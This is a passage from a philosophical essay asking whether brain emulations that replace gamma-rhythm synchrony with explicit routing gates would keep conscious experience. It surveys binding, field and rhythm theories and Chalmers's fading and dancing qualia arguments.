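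The builder would therefore have to give each active group an explicit label, a number for its object, such as 1 for red and square and 2 for blue and circle. A detector would multiply its response by 1.32 if two labels matched and by 0.68 if they did not. The emulation would also need a process to assign the labels. On the synchrony hypothesis, the connections between cells do the grouping in the brain by synchronising cells that respond to a continuous contour. The labelling process would have to group features as the original brain does, including its mistakes, since people who glance at a crowded scene sometimes report one object's colour on another's shape.

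Labels could also distinguish more objects than synchrony can. If spikes within 5 ms of one another count as simultaneous, a 25 ms gamma cycle has room for at most five objects. A computer could label hundreds at once, so a builder who wanted an accurate copy would have to impose a limit.

#### Why binding might matter for awareness

Engel and Singer argued in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness* (2001) that millisecond synchrony may be crucial for conscious processing. They reviewed evidence that synchrony changes during arousal, the integration of features into objects, attention and working memory, all of which they considered important for awareness. They thought that, because people are conscious of whole objects, the mechanism that integrates features into objects should be part of the explanation of consciousness.

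In 1997, Fries, Engel, Singer and colleagues showed each eye of a cat a different image, so that the animal perceived one and suppressed the other. Cells in early visual cortex that represented the perceived image became more synchronized, and those that represented the suppressed image became less so, while their firing rates hardly differed. This is strong but correlational evidence that awareness follows synchrony when rates stay the same. The cats may have perceived one image over the other because the more synchronized spikes had more effect on later areas, as CTC would predict.

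Synchrony is not enough for awareness, since Galuske and colleagues found strong gamma rhythms in anesthetized cats. Engel and Singer's argument rests only on the weaker claim that awareness requires bound objects and that the brain binds them by timing. If timing only binds objects, an emulation with accurate labels would have everything the argument requires. Some theories, however, treat the timing itself as part of consciousness, and on those theories labels would not be enough.

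#### Roelfsema's alternative

Pieter Roelfsema, who took part in the 1997 study of cats, now rejects binding by synchrony. The subtitle of his 2023 review, *Solving the binding problem*, states that neurons "don't need to oscillate or synchronize" to form assemblies. He argues that the brain binds an object's features by raising the firing rates of all the neurons that represent it, which amounts to directing attention to the object.

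Some of the evidence comes from his own laboratory, where monkeys had to work out which of several curves was connected to a particular point. V1 cells responding to the relevant curve fired more than those responding to the others. In a 2004 study, Roelfsema, Victor Lamme and Henk Spekreijse found that synchrony between V1 cells was unrelated to whether the contours they responded to belonged together.

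Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues describe an experiment that ties the extra firing to perception. Monkeys looked for a square made of short lines on a background of lines at another angle. At first, V1 cells responded the same way whether their part of the image belonged to the square or the background. Later, cells responding to the square fired more, but only on trials in which the monkey detected it. Mashour and colleagues attribute this later firing to feedback from higher areas. In 2020 they suggested, as a hypothesis for future work to test, that labelling an object's features with extra firing brings the object into awareness.

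If Roelfsema is right, gates can do much of the binding, because they work by raising firing rates. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and attention raises the rates of the red and square groups from 10 to 13 while blue and circle stay at 10. Detectors that multiply their inputs then give 169 for red square, 130 for red circle, 130 for blue square and 100 for blue circle. The attended red square gives the strongest response, but the blue circle gives the weakest, below two combinations that are not in the scene. Raised rates can therefore bind one object at a time, and the brain has to shift attention to bind the next.

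The controller still has to identify which groups to raise together. Mashour and colleagues describe extra firing spreading through the connections between areas, so that attending to one feature selects the others. A gated emulation could copy this by opening gates according to the attended location, which both the red and the square cells represent in early visual areas.

If synchrony binds features, the brain could bind several objects at once, each with its own phase, whereas binding by raised firing rates would be serial and slow. People take longer to judge whether two points lie on the same curve when the points are further apart along it, and in monkeys the extra firing in V1 reaches more distant parts of the curve later. These findings favour raised rates for difficult groupings of this kind. They are weaker evidence about how the brain binds a single familiar object, whose features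 people seem to combine at a glance, perhaps because some cells already respond to the whole combination.

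## Theories that make rhythmic timing part of consciousness

A gate or a label can replace a rhythm if the rhythm only delivers signals or marks which of them belong together. But several philosophers and neuroscientists think the rhythm is part of what experience consists of, so an emulation without it would lack some or all of the original person's experience even if every signal reached the right place. They disagree about what the rhythm is, which affects whether a detailed computer simulation could contain it.

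### Two readings of "timing matters"

Suppose 10,000 neurons in a brain fire in step at 40 cycles per second. Their spikes are related in time, with most falling within a few milliseconds of each other once every 25 ms. The tissue also changes physically, as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes 40 times a second and together produce an electric field that oscillates at the same rate.

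A spike-level emulation on an ordinary computer reproduces the timing relations between spikes but not the physical rhythm. The spike times it calculates are as close together as those in the brain. But the computer's transistors switch billions of times a second whatever program it runs, and simulating a gamma rhythm does not make charge in the machine swing 40 times a second. A more detailed program would describe the brain's field more accurately but still would not produce it.

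The claim that timing matters to consciousness can therefore mean two things. The relational reading is that consciousness consists partly in relations among the times at which neurons fire, and a spike-level emulation has those relations. The physical reading is that consciousness consists partly in a physical rhythm or field, and no simulation on an ordinary computer contains one. A gated emulation lacks both the relations and the physical rhythm.

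The readings differ most clearly when a simulation runs slowly. The human-scale model built at Fudan University ran at 1/120th of natural speed. At that speed, a 25 ms gamma cycle takes three seconds. A processor may also calculate two spikes one after the other even though they are simultaneous in the model. Neither fact matters on the relational reading if the relevant time is the time inside the model. If the spikes must instead coincide in real time, an ordinary computer would not meet that requirement, but some neuromorphic chips could, because their artificial neurons send one another real electrical pulses.

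Supporters of both readings rely mostly on evidence that synchrony accompanies experience, which does not show that synchrony is part of experience. The two would also occur together if synchrony helped signals reach the areas that produce experience, as CTC would suggest, or if it resulted from signals spreading through the brain, as in coherence through communication. To favour a constitutive role, an experiment would have to change the synchrony while keeping everything it transmits the same, and find that the experience changed.

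The correlation has exceptions besides Galuske and colleagues' anesthetized cats. The anesthetic ketamine increases gamma activity, but it is a doubtful counterexample because many people remember vivid dreams after it. Castro and colleagues reported in 2013 that gamma coherence between distant parts of the cortex almost disappears in cats during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. If cats also dream during REM sleep, experience does not need long-distance gamma coherence, though it might still need gamma rhythms within each area.

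### Synchrony as a pattern of firing

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in the National Humanities Center's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (2010) that consciousness arises at an intermediate level of perception. Early visual areas detect disconnected edges, and late ones recognise a rose from any angle. Prinz places consciousness between them because the areas there represent whole shapes from a particular viewpoint, which is also how people experience them.

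A person can process a shape at that level without being conscious of it, so the theory adds a second condition, attention. Prinz uses "attention" for the process that makes a representation available to working memory, according to a review of his 2012 book *The Conscious Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. In his theory, rhythmic firing is the neural basis of this process. The bookseller Ex Libris describes the book as arguing that the flow of information into memory depends on synchronized firing, which Prinz also connects with the unity of consciousness.

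Prinz calls the neural side of an experience a "vectorwave". The vector is the pattern of activity by which a population of cells represents a feature such as a shape, and the wave is the population's gamma rhythm. On his theory, a person is conscious of a shape when an intermediate-level vectorwave makes the shape available to working memory.

So far, the rhythm could be only a means of access, as in workspace theory, and a gate that opened the same route to working memory would work equally well. Prinz rules this out with neurofunctionalism, his view that the psychological role and the neural mechanism that fills it are both essential to consciousness. The link between gamma and attention is not evidence that the mechanism is essential, because the link would be just as strong if only the psychological role mattered. A defender could compare consciousness with water, which people first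 identified by how it looks and behaves. They then discovered that it is H₂O, and would not now count a liquid with a different composition as water. But the comparison helps only if the underlying mechanism settles what consciousness is, which is the point in dispute.

Prinz was more cautious about machines. In "Level-Headed Mysterianism and Artificial Experience" (2003), he argued that nobody can find out whether a conscious computer is possible. A brain has many levels of organisation, and in humans they all occur together. To learn which of them consciousness needs, researchers would have to change a lower level, for instance by replacing neurons with chips, while keeping the psychological level the same. But the person would still claim to be conscious whether or not it was true, because such claims belong to the psychological level.

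Prinz's 2003 paper is about computers in general, not emulations that route by gates, so the views attributed to him here are inferred. A gated emulation lacks the gamma vectorwaves that his book treats as essential to consciousness. A spike-level emulation has the firing pattern of a vectorwave, and a machine that physically oscillated in the gamma range would be even closer to a brain. The 2003 argument leaves open whether either of these would be conscious. It also implies that no one could confirm that the gated emulation would not be.

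A theory can give synchrony a role in consciousness without making it essential. Schmidt, Culbertson and colleagues (2021), in *What is it Like to Be a Bot*, propose that conscious representations in the human brain depend on synchronized feedback and nested oscillations, but they also expect artificial agents to have such representations. To model how the brain groups the parts of a representation, they suggest an algorithm that keeps a fixed number of the most active units and silences the rest, which is a kind of explicit gate. Their paper is a short proposal without experiments, but it shows that one can accept the neuroscience Prinz relies on and still reach the opposite conclusion about gates.

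#### Varela and Thompson on large-scale synchrony

In "The Brainweb" (2001), the biologist Francisco Varela and three colleagues argued that a unified moment of cognition depends on temporary links between distant brain areas. They considered phase synchrony over several frequency bands the most plausible way to form those links. In "Radical Embodiment", published the same year, the philosopher Evan Thompson and Varela proposed looking for the basis of consciousness in large, short-lived patterns of brain activity rather than in particular circuits or types of neuron.

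Their best-known evidence comes from a 1999 experiment by Eugenio Rodriguez, Varela and colleagues. Participants looked at high-contrast pictures of faces, which are easy to recognise upright but tend to look like meaningless shapes upside down. When participants recognised a face, gamma rhythms synchronised between scalp electrodes far apart from each other. The rhythms then fell strongly out of step, and synchronised again around the time participants pressed a button. Thompson and Varela could interpret this as one moment of experience giving way to the next.

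Tiny eye movements might explain the result. Yuval-Greenberg and colleagues showed in 2008 that these movements can produce bursts of gamma activity in scalp recordings a few hundred milliseconds after a picture appears. If people's eyes move differently when they recognise a face, electrodes far apart could pick up the same muscle signal. Even without this problem, the face experiment shows only that synchrony and recognition occur together. The Cogitate Consortium's recordings from inside the skull, which muscle signals affect less, did not show the long-distance phase synchrony that the workspace theory predicted.

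Thompson and Varela's theory favours the relational reading, because a large-scale pattern is a relation among groups of cells. A gated emulation would lack the pattern, but a spike-level emulation or a population model that keeps phase could have it. But they also held that the processes crucial for consciousness extend across the brain, the body and the world. *Is Consciousness Embodied?*, by Prinz, cites them among the supporters of embodied accounts for this reason. On this view, an emulated brain would need at least an emulated body and surroundings to be conscious. Even those might not be enough, since Thompson and Varela saw the mind as continuous with life and with an organism's activity of maintaining itself. That objection would apply to oscillating hardware too, unless the hardware maintained itself as an organism does.

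#### Ward's thalamic core

The psychologist Lawrence Ward and Greenwood developed a model of attention in which the thalamus controls cortical rhythms. In 2011 Ward proposed a theory of consciousness in which the cortex computes the possible contents of experience and a synchronized group of neurons in the thalamus gives rise to the experience itself. *the role of the thalamus in human consciousness*, a summary of a lecture by Ward, adds that inhibitory cells in the thalamic reticular nucleus select which contents reach this group.

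Ward and Guevara (2022) restate Ward's four-part argument in *Qualia and Phenomenal Consciousness Arise From the Information Structure*. First, people experience the results of cortical computation but not the computation itself, so they see a face but not the steps that assemble it. Second, damage to the thalamus can remove consciousness even when the cortex is largely intact, as in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan, who lived for just over ten years without responding to anything. Third, about 90 percent of the traffic between the non-sensory thalamus and the cortex runs from cortex to thalamus, as one would expect if the cortex sent its results there. Fourth, the thalamus is a main source and controller of the synchrony that accompanies experience.

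These facts support the claim that consciousness depends on the thalamus more than the claim that it takes place there. If the thalamus only kept the cortex awake and coordinated, losing it would still remove all experience, while losing a cortical area would remove only some contents. The fourth part also does not show that the thalamus's synchrony is the experience, since the thalamus could control synchrony in order to control the flow of signals. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* makes a similar suggestion, that CTC might operate for attended signals, while coherence is a by-product when areas exchange information that does not reach consciousness.

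If Ward's 2011 theory requires only synchronized firing in a thalamic core, a spike-level emulation that includes the thalamus could meet its requirements, but a gated emulation could not. This inference assumes the relational reading, and Ward has since moved towards the physical reading.

### Synchrony as the source of a field

#### Why synchrony strengthens a field

Electric fields add together, so synchronized neurons produce a stronger field, an effect separate from routing. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons contributes a swing of size 1 to the field at one location. If the swings are in step, they total 10,000. If their phases are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically √10,000, or 100. Synchrony therefore makes the field 100 times stronger without any extra spikes. Even a weak synchronization of 0.1, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Akam and Kullmann used, gives a total of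 about 1,000.

Ward and Guevara argue that the field generated by the thalamic core is what a person experiences, because of how fields integrate information. Neurons combine information through synapses, which takes time and requires connections, whereas the fields of nearby neurons combine almost instantly, whether or not the neurons are connected. But fields weaken quickly with distance. Beyond a few centimetres, unsynchronized activity is indistinguishable from noise, so only highly synchronized groups contribute to an integrated field.

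Epileptic seizures involve very strong synchrony but often remove consciousness, so a strong field is not enough for consciousness. Ward and Guevara therefore require the field to be complex as well as integrated. They acknowledge that they can't identify what distinguishes the conscious field from the others in the brain. They find a minimum strength implausible because it would deny experience to small animals. Since fields have no edges, this leaves them without a clear boundary to explain why two people sitting side by side in the same electromagnetic field have separate minds.

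Ward and Guevara also regard consciousness as a property of living, behaving things, which need a model of their surroundings to act. On their theory, a gated emulation and a spike-level emulation would both lack the field. A machine with an integrated, complex field might still not be conscious because it would not be alive. These conclusions follow from the theory and are not their own statements about emulations.

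#### McFadden's conscious field

Johnjoe McFadden, a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey, makes the most explicit claim about computers. In 2002 he proposed the conscious electromagnetic information (CEMI) theory, which holds that neurons do most of the brain's work unconsciously and that consciousness is the electromagnetic field that synchronized neurons generate. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (McFadden, 2025) gives the latest version of the argument and applies it to machines.

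McFadden starts from the binding problem, the question of why people experience a single scene. He thinks no arrangement of separate pieces of matter could explain this, whereas a field is already a single thing that combines the contributions of all its sources. Signals in step reinforce one another in the field and signals out of step cancel, so synchrony determines which information enters consciousness. The field's unity would also explain why people can walk and hum without thinking but can't do long division while holding a conversation.

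In this theory, the field also acts on neurons. When a neuron is close to its firing threshold, a change of less than a millivolt across its membrane can affect whether it fires. In experiments on slices of brain tissue, neurons influenced one another through fields, without synapses. McFadden therefore treats the field as the cause of willed actions.

He also cites recordings in which the neurons that encoded an item in working memory changed from one trial to the next while the electric field stayed the same. He takes this to show that the field stores the memory, but the field is a sum of many neurons' contributions, and different contributions can have the same sum. If two neurons contribute 3 and 7 on one trial and 4 and 6 on the next, the total is 10 both times, so a stable total does not show that the brain uses it.

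#### What a computer could calculate about the field

The physics gives a precise way to compare a field with its simulation. To a good approximation, the field's effect on neuron i is a weighted sum of the currents in the other neurons:

effect(i) = Σⱼ K(i, j) × current(j)

where K(i, j) depends on the distance between the neurons and on the tissue between them. A program can calculate this sum in the same way that it adds up synaptic inputs. Ward and Guevara make the related point that once the charges and their movements are known, Maxwell's equations determine the field completely. The field then contains no information that the neurons lack, and an emulation at the level of electrophysiology could include all its effects on firing.

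McFadden would reply that the calculation does not unify anything. His earlier paper *Carving Nature at Its Joints* gives the example of a computer that predicts the weather. The last logic gate outputs "rain", and everything that went into the forecast contributed to that output. But the earlier gates operated at earlier times, so no physical object ever contains all that information together. A field does contain its information together, and McFadden thinks this is how consciousness differs from a calculation.

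This reply is weak because physical unity is common. The field around a power line is as much a single field as the one in a brain, so unity alone can't be what makes a field conscious. *Sensing Qualia* questions whether the brain's fields drive thought or are mostly by-products of it. *Problems with theories that equate consciousness with information or information processing* objects that McFadden never explains how the information in the field relates to consciousness.

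McFadden has also taken different positions on whether a machine without a conscious field could be intelligent. In *Consciousness*, he treats intelligence as something any suitable information processor can have. In the 2025 paper, he argues that general intelligence requires consciousness and therefore a field. The formula above counts against the later position, because if a program can calculate every effect the field has on neurons, an emulated brain should solve the same problems as the original. The field theory could still be right that the emulation would have no experience.

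#### Building a machine with a field

Engineers try to keep the components of a computer from influencing one another through fields, and McFadden thinks this is why ordinary computers are not conscious. On his view, neither a gated nor a spike-level emulation would be conscious if it ran on such a computer. He proposes a hybrid computer in which one part performs ordinary logic, another processes information through interfering waves, and a third lets the resulting field change how the logic gates behave. His theory predicts that this machine would be conscious.

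He finds some encouragement in a 1990s experiment at the University of Sussex, where researchers used artificial evolution to configure a chip to distinguish two musical tones. They started with random configurations and kept the ones that did slightly better. After 5,000 generations the chip did the task well, but some components it needed had no wired connection to its inputs or outputs. The researchers suspected that these components influenced the rest through fields. The experiment suggests that a circuit can make use of field effects, but it has no bearing on whether such a circuit feels anything.

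McFadden's theory requires an electromagnetic field that arises from the signals and acts back on them. Adding a 40 Hz oscillator to a computer running a gated emulation would not meet this requirement, because the oscillator's field would carry no information from the emulation and would not affect it.

### Rhythms in living tissue

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar conclusion about computers without identifying consciousness with a field. His earlier argument, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, was based on metabolism. He argued that a living brain and a computer can share coarse features, such as perceiving and deciding, while differing in what they do at a finer grain. He concluded only that there is no reason to think an artificial system of the usual kind would have experience relevantly similar to a human's.

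His later work makes rhythms one of the fine-grained features that matter for consciousness. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, calls his view the neural dynamics of subjectivity. Nervous systems combine targeted interactions between cells with large-scale patterns such as the waves in an EEG, and he conjectures that this combination is pivotal to felt experience. He also thinks it matters that evolved nervous systems give an animal a point of view by linking its senses to its actions. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Inferring Consciousness in Phylogenetically Distant Organisms*, applies the view to animals whose brains are very different from human brains.

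#### Evidence from flies

Much of the evidence comes from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory in Queensland. When researchers moved a shape past a fly, its brain produced a response at 20 to 30 cycles per second, in the beta range, along with a slower one. Reward affected only the faster response, which was also the only one to shrink in a sleep-like state.

In a 2020 experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Flies normally prefer large objects, and the large object's flicker dominated their brain activity. The researchers then used light to activate a reward circuit whenever the small object appeared. The flies became more likely to attend to the small object, and their beta rhythm locked in phase to its flicker.

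Godfrey-Smith acknowledges that changing a rhythm directly would be more convincing. The fly experiment changed what the fly found rewarding, and the change in rhythm followed. Coherence through communication also predicts this, because a signal that the fly attends to affects its brain more and so shows up more clearly in the brain's rhythms. Godfrey-Smith mentions experiments on people in which electrical stimulation of the scalp did change a rhythm, making a slow oscillation more synchronized, and improved memory. Those results suggest that rhythms do something useful, but they concern performance in memory tasks, which a rhythm could improve by helping brain areas communicate.

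Rhythms that resemble human ones occur in bees, flies and octopuses, and simpler ones occur even in jellyfish-like animals. This could mean nervous systems oscillate whether or not the oscillations do anything. Godfrey-Smith finds it more telling that the rhythms also change with attention, sleep and anesthesia in animals so distantly related to humans. But a shared circuit design could produce that pattern too. If loops of excitation and inhibition tend to oscillate, anything that changes their activity will change the rhythms.

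Another objection, from the philosopher Ned Block, is that electric lights and similar sources constantly expose brains to flicker, which should disturb their rhythms. If these rhythms matter a great deal to consciousness, he asked, why does experience not change in obvious ways? Godfrey-Smith called this a good question. Part of the answer may be that most artificial light flickers too fast to affect the large-scale rhythms much. Slower flicker does alter experience, and many people see moving patterns under a strobe light at about ten flashes per second. But the light could produce these patterns by driving visual cells directly, so they do not show that brain rhythms are responsible.

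#### Why a simulated rhythm would not count

*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) bases its case against simulation on a contrast between spikes and rhythms. Spikes can be moved to a computer and have "a kind of physical reality" there, because one part of the machine really does affect another. A computer can also calculate a rhythm, but the rhythm is then only represented in the machine and doesn't happen there. In a brain, ions moving across billions of membranes interact with the firing of the cells.

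The difference between the two cases is less clear than this suggests. In a detailed emulation, the stored membrane voltages also have effects, because they determine which simulated cells fire next. If a simulated spike is real because it affects the rest of the system, a simulated voltage seems real for the same reason. Godfrey-Smith could reply that a rhythm depends on the sizes and shapes of the parts that sustain it, and that a computer's memory has nothing corresponding to them. He would then need a reason to think that those sizes and shapes matter to experience.

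His point about spikes does identify a gap in some emulations. If the rhythms consist partly of voltage changes too small to cause spikes, an emulation that tracks only spikes and synapses could fail even to describe part of them. A 2006 experiment by Melanie Wilke and colleagues suggests that this omission could matter. When a target disappeared from a monkey's awareness, the firing of cells in V1 hardly changed, but the local field potential there did, mainly at 9 to 30 cycles per second. A spike-level emulation that also modeled voltages would capture the difference.

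Godfrey-Smith also argues from what experience is like. At any moment a person has something at the centre of attention, along with a mood, an energy level, background sounds and bodily feelings. He calls the whole an experiential profile, and suggests that large-scale activity that many influences modify at once has the right structure to explain it. The argument is speculative, as he says, and it supports the relational reading at least as well as the physical one, because a simulated pattern that the same influences modified would have the same structure.

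Godfrey-Smith concludes that a conscious machine would need different hardware. The parts of its network would need something like cell membranes, and their sizes and shapes would have to affect its rhythms. It would not have to be alive or contain the same materials as a brain. Anil Seth similarly argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious systems, so his theory allows for degrees. A gated emulation is less like a brain than a spike-level one, and a machine with real rhythms would be more like a brain than either.

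#### Hunt and Schooler's resonance theory

Tam Hunt and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler extend the role of rhythm beyond nervous systems. In "The Easy Part of the Hard Problem" (2019), they propose that all physical processes involve some minimal consciousness, and that shared resonance combines these tiny consciousnesses into a mind like a human's. They argue that when parts of a brain oscillate together, they exchange much more information, much faster, and a richer consciousness results. In mammals, they attribute this to a combination of gamma, beta and theta synchrony, and they draw on Fries's work to explain it.

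In this argument, rhythm makes communication faster and fuller. The theory also assumes that minimal consciousness belongs to physical processes, so the parts of the machine would have to combine, not the neurons it simulates. Without that premise, a gated emulation that exchanged as much information as quickly would qualify, and the theory would belong with the workspace theory. Hunt's later work also points to this physical reading, since he co-wrote *Electromagnetic-field theories of qualia*, a survey of theories that place experience in physical fields.

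A processor's clock makes its transistors switch in step billions of times a second, and they exchange enormous amounts of information. Taken literally, the test of shared resonance and fast communication therefore has the awkward implication that an ordinary computer chip might have a rich consciousness whatever program it runs. A gated emulation and a spreadsheet would then differ little in consciousness. Hunt and Schooler could add a condition that excludes clocked chips, but they would have to base it on something other than resonance.

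### Verdicts on three kinds of system

The table shows what each theory implies for an emulation that routes by gates, a spike-level emulation on an ordinary computer, and hardware whose own activity oscillates. "Inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from the theory that its author has not stated for that kind of system.

| Theory | Gated emulation | Spike-level emulation | Hardware that physically oscillates |
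|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz | Lacks the gamma activity his book requires, though nobody could confirm that it has no experience (inferred) | Unknowable (inferred from his view of computers) | Unknowable, though closer to a brain (inferred) |
| Varela and Thompson | No (inferred) | Possibly, with an emulated body and surroundings (inferred) | Possibly, if it has a body and maintains itself as an organism does (inferred) |
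| Ward, 2011 version | No (inferred) | Possibly, if it includes the thalamus (inferred) | Possibly, if it reproduces the thalamic core (inferred) |
| Ward and Guevara | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only with an integrated and complex field, and perhaps only if alive (inferred) |
| McFadden | No, as for all conventional computers | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the signals create the field and the field acts back on them |
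| Godfrey-Smith | No reason to expect human-like experience | The same, because the rhythm is only modelled | Possibly, if it has membrane-like parts and a point of view |
| Hunt and Schooler | Depends on the chip's own resonance, not on the gates (inferred) | The same (inferred) | Possibly, if its parts share a resonance (inferred) |

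## Whether equivalent routing preserves conscious experience

On the workspace theory a gated emulation could be conscious, and on most theories that make timing part of experience it could not. There is also a more general argument for replacing rhythms with gates, which does not depend on any one theory of consciousness:

1. Rhythms contribute to experience only by setting effective weights.
2. An explicit gate can set the same weights.
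3. Experience depends only on the organisation that those weights fix, meaning which groups of neurons affect which others, when and how strongly.
4. So an emulation that routes by gates has the same experience as the brain it copies.

The argument that equivalent routing preserves experience rests mainly on the claim that experience depends only on organisation. If that is true, a rhythm can matter to experience only by affecting the organisation, which is nearly the same as claiming that rhythms matter only because they route signals. But the claim about rhythms could be true even if experience depends on more than organisation. Suppose consciousness needs living cells, and the rhythms in those cells only route signals. Replacing the rhythm with a gate inside a living brain would then preserve experience, while a computer emulation would lack experience with or without rhythms. Whether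 a gate loses something that a rhythmic emulation would keep is therefore a separate question from whether any emulation has experience, and most of the published debate is about the second question.

### Whether rhythms only set weights

The claim about rhythms is too narrow if taken literally, because gamma also seems to affect learning and the noise that neurons share. A defender can broaden it to say that rhythms matter to experience only through their effects on which neurons fire and how synapses change. An explicit gate would then have to reproduce all of those effects.

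If coherence is a by-product of communication, the rhythm does not control how strongly each signal is passed on. The only remaining risk in removing the rhythm would then be that its timing is part of conscious experience.

The widened claim is incompatible with that possibility but doesn't disprove it. The recordings from cats that saw two competing images fit both views. A defender of gates can say that synchrony only gave the spikes more effect on later areas, and Prinz could say that it was part of the perceiving.

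### Whether a gate can set the same weights

The engineering is the least disputed step. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that gating mechanisms that select information for further processing appear possible to build in conventional systems.

But whether two systems have "the same weights" depends on the time window over which the weights are compared. In the two-pathway example, the steady gates matched only the average over whole cycles. A gate that matched the weight at every instant would have to rise and fall 40 times a second, so it would itself be rhythmic. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that variation within a cycle doesn't matter to experience.

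### Functional grain

The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gives the standard account of what it means for two systems to share a functional organisation in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) A system's functional organisation consists of its components, the states each component can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the others and on outside inputs, whatever the components are made of. The same brain can be described this way at many levels of detail, from two interacting hemispheres down to billions of interacting neurons.

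Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance is that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has the same kind of experience. The grain is fine enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient, "although a coarser level might also work".

A small example shows when a gate is too coarse. Suppose a sending group and a receiving group each have only two possible phases, 0° and 180°, and signals get through when the phases match. The fine-grained description has four combined states, while the coarse one has two, open and closed. Both phases advance by half a cycle every 12.5 ms, so matching groups keep matching, and the coarse description predicts the routing perfectly. Now suppose a brief input shifts the receiving group by half a cycle, but only if that group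 is at 0° when the input arrives.

| Sender's phase | Receiver's phase | Gate before the input | Gate after the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | Open | Closed |
| 180° | 180° | Open | Open |
| 180° | 0° | Closed | Open |
| 0° | 180° | Closed | Closed |

A model that stores only "open" cannot predict whether the input will close the gate. Battaglia and colleagues found something similar in their simulated areas, where a pulse reliably reversed the direction of influence only at a suitable phase.

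Chalmers's principle therefore does not by itself justify using a coarse gate. It would cover a gated emulation if the gates determined everything the brain is disposed to do, but that has to be shown. A gate that closed at random half the time would give the right odds but often the wrong response. Demanding the right response every time seems too strict, because chance events in a person's own synapses would also alter some responses, and few people think experience depends on those.

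#### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers supports the principle with two thought experiments. In Fading Qualia, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one by one with silicon chips, each of which does exactly what its neuron did. Suppose the resulting all-silicon system has no experience. Either experience vanishes at a single replacement, so that replacing one neuron can eliminate a whole field of vision, or it fades. If it fades, a person partway through the process watches a basketball game and sincerely describes bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. This person reasons perfectly well but is wrong about all of his experiences. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that experience does not fade.

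A gradual switch to gates cannot follow this procedure. A chip that copies a neuron sends its spikes at the right moments, so neighbouring cells respond as before. A gated model of a patch of cortex holds only averages, not spike times. An engineer could add a generator that turns the averages into plausible volleys, but their phases would be invented, and the living neighbours would respond differently. The half-converted person would no longer have the original organisation, which the thought experiment requires at every step.

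A defender can make the argument again at the coarser grain. Suppose a finished gated emulation makes all the judgements the original person would make, but has duller experiences. It would then be rational but systematically wrong about its own experience, which Chalmers finds implausible. I think this supports gates better than the principle itself does, because it requires only that gates preserve a person's judgements.

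Chalmers's argument is weakest where it links judgement to experience. He observes that in every familiar case, conscious beings can judge their experiences accurately unless distraction or irrationality interferes. But every familiar case is a living brain in which judgement and rhythms occur together, so these cases cannot show whether experience goes with judgement or with rhythms.

Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also points out that the principle is conditional, so it could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. His own reply to the thought experiment assumes that conscious neural activity has a certain holistic structure, and he calls this assumption the reply's greatest weakness. Synchrony across large parts of the brain would be one candidate for such a structure, but the reply does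 not depend on rhythms.

#### Switching back and forth

In Chalmers's Dancing Qualia thought experiment, a surgeon installs a silicon copy of one small brain circuit beside the original, with a switch between them. Suppose the person sees red when the neurons are in use and would see blue when the chips are. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make the colour jump between red and blue, but the person would notice nothing, because the circuit's effects on the rest of the brain would stay the same. Chalmers finds this even less plausible than fading qualia.

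Chalmers grants that the argument has loopholes. It does not apply directly to a copy that runs much faster or slower than the original, because nobody could swap parts between them, though he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience. It also does not rule out changes in how a person experiences things they are not attending to. He finds this second loophole unattractive because experience would then depend on organisation at the centre of attention and on something else at the edges.

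The loophole is wider for gates. Communication through coherence covers ignored signals as well as attended ones, and a gate might let through slightly more or less of an ignored signal than the rhythm did. The emulation's organisation would then differ in small ways from the brain's, so Chalmers's principle would not rule out a person losing or gaining some background experience without noticing.

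### How much detail a copy needs

Many arguments for functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on its material, start from multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines this as the thesis that many different physical kinds can realize one mental kind, such as pain. In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam called such cases "overwhelmingly probable".

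In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Rosa Cao argued that the bet that minds could be made of other materials looks much worse now, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. If neurons only sent all-or-nothing pulses, many devices could replace them. But neurons also respond to chemical signals that neither excite nor inhibit in any simple way, alter their own structure, and interact with glia, the non-neuronal cells around them. Their metabolism is also closely tied to their signalling. For example, some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it, release it and let it through. Each further requirement excludes more materials, until perhaps only something very like a neuron would work.

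A functionalist can reply that a copy needs only the details that affect the mind. Blood brings oxygen to neurons, for example, but a pump that delivered oxygen equally well could replace it. Chalmers says that if glia play a significant role, they belong to the organisation and the surgeon replaces them too. He adds that a brain's atoms and molecules change constantly while experience presumably does not, so at least some physical detail is irrelevant.

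Gamma rhythms fall between these cases. Their frequency varies with an image's contrast and size, and people do not notice the changes, so an emulation probably does not need to reproduce the exact frequency. But Drebitz and colleagues showed that the phase of V4's rhythm determined how much a volley of spikes disturbed a monkey's response, so phase is not just upkeep, as the oxygen supply is. A functionalist who wants to leave phase out has to show that a gate preserves whatever the brain uses it for.

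Cao's argument makes it less likely that a gated emulation shares the brain's fine-grained organisation, but it does not show that a system with a somewhat different organisation lacks experience. People's brains differ in many details, and all of them are presumably conscious.

### Whether biological mechanism matters

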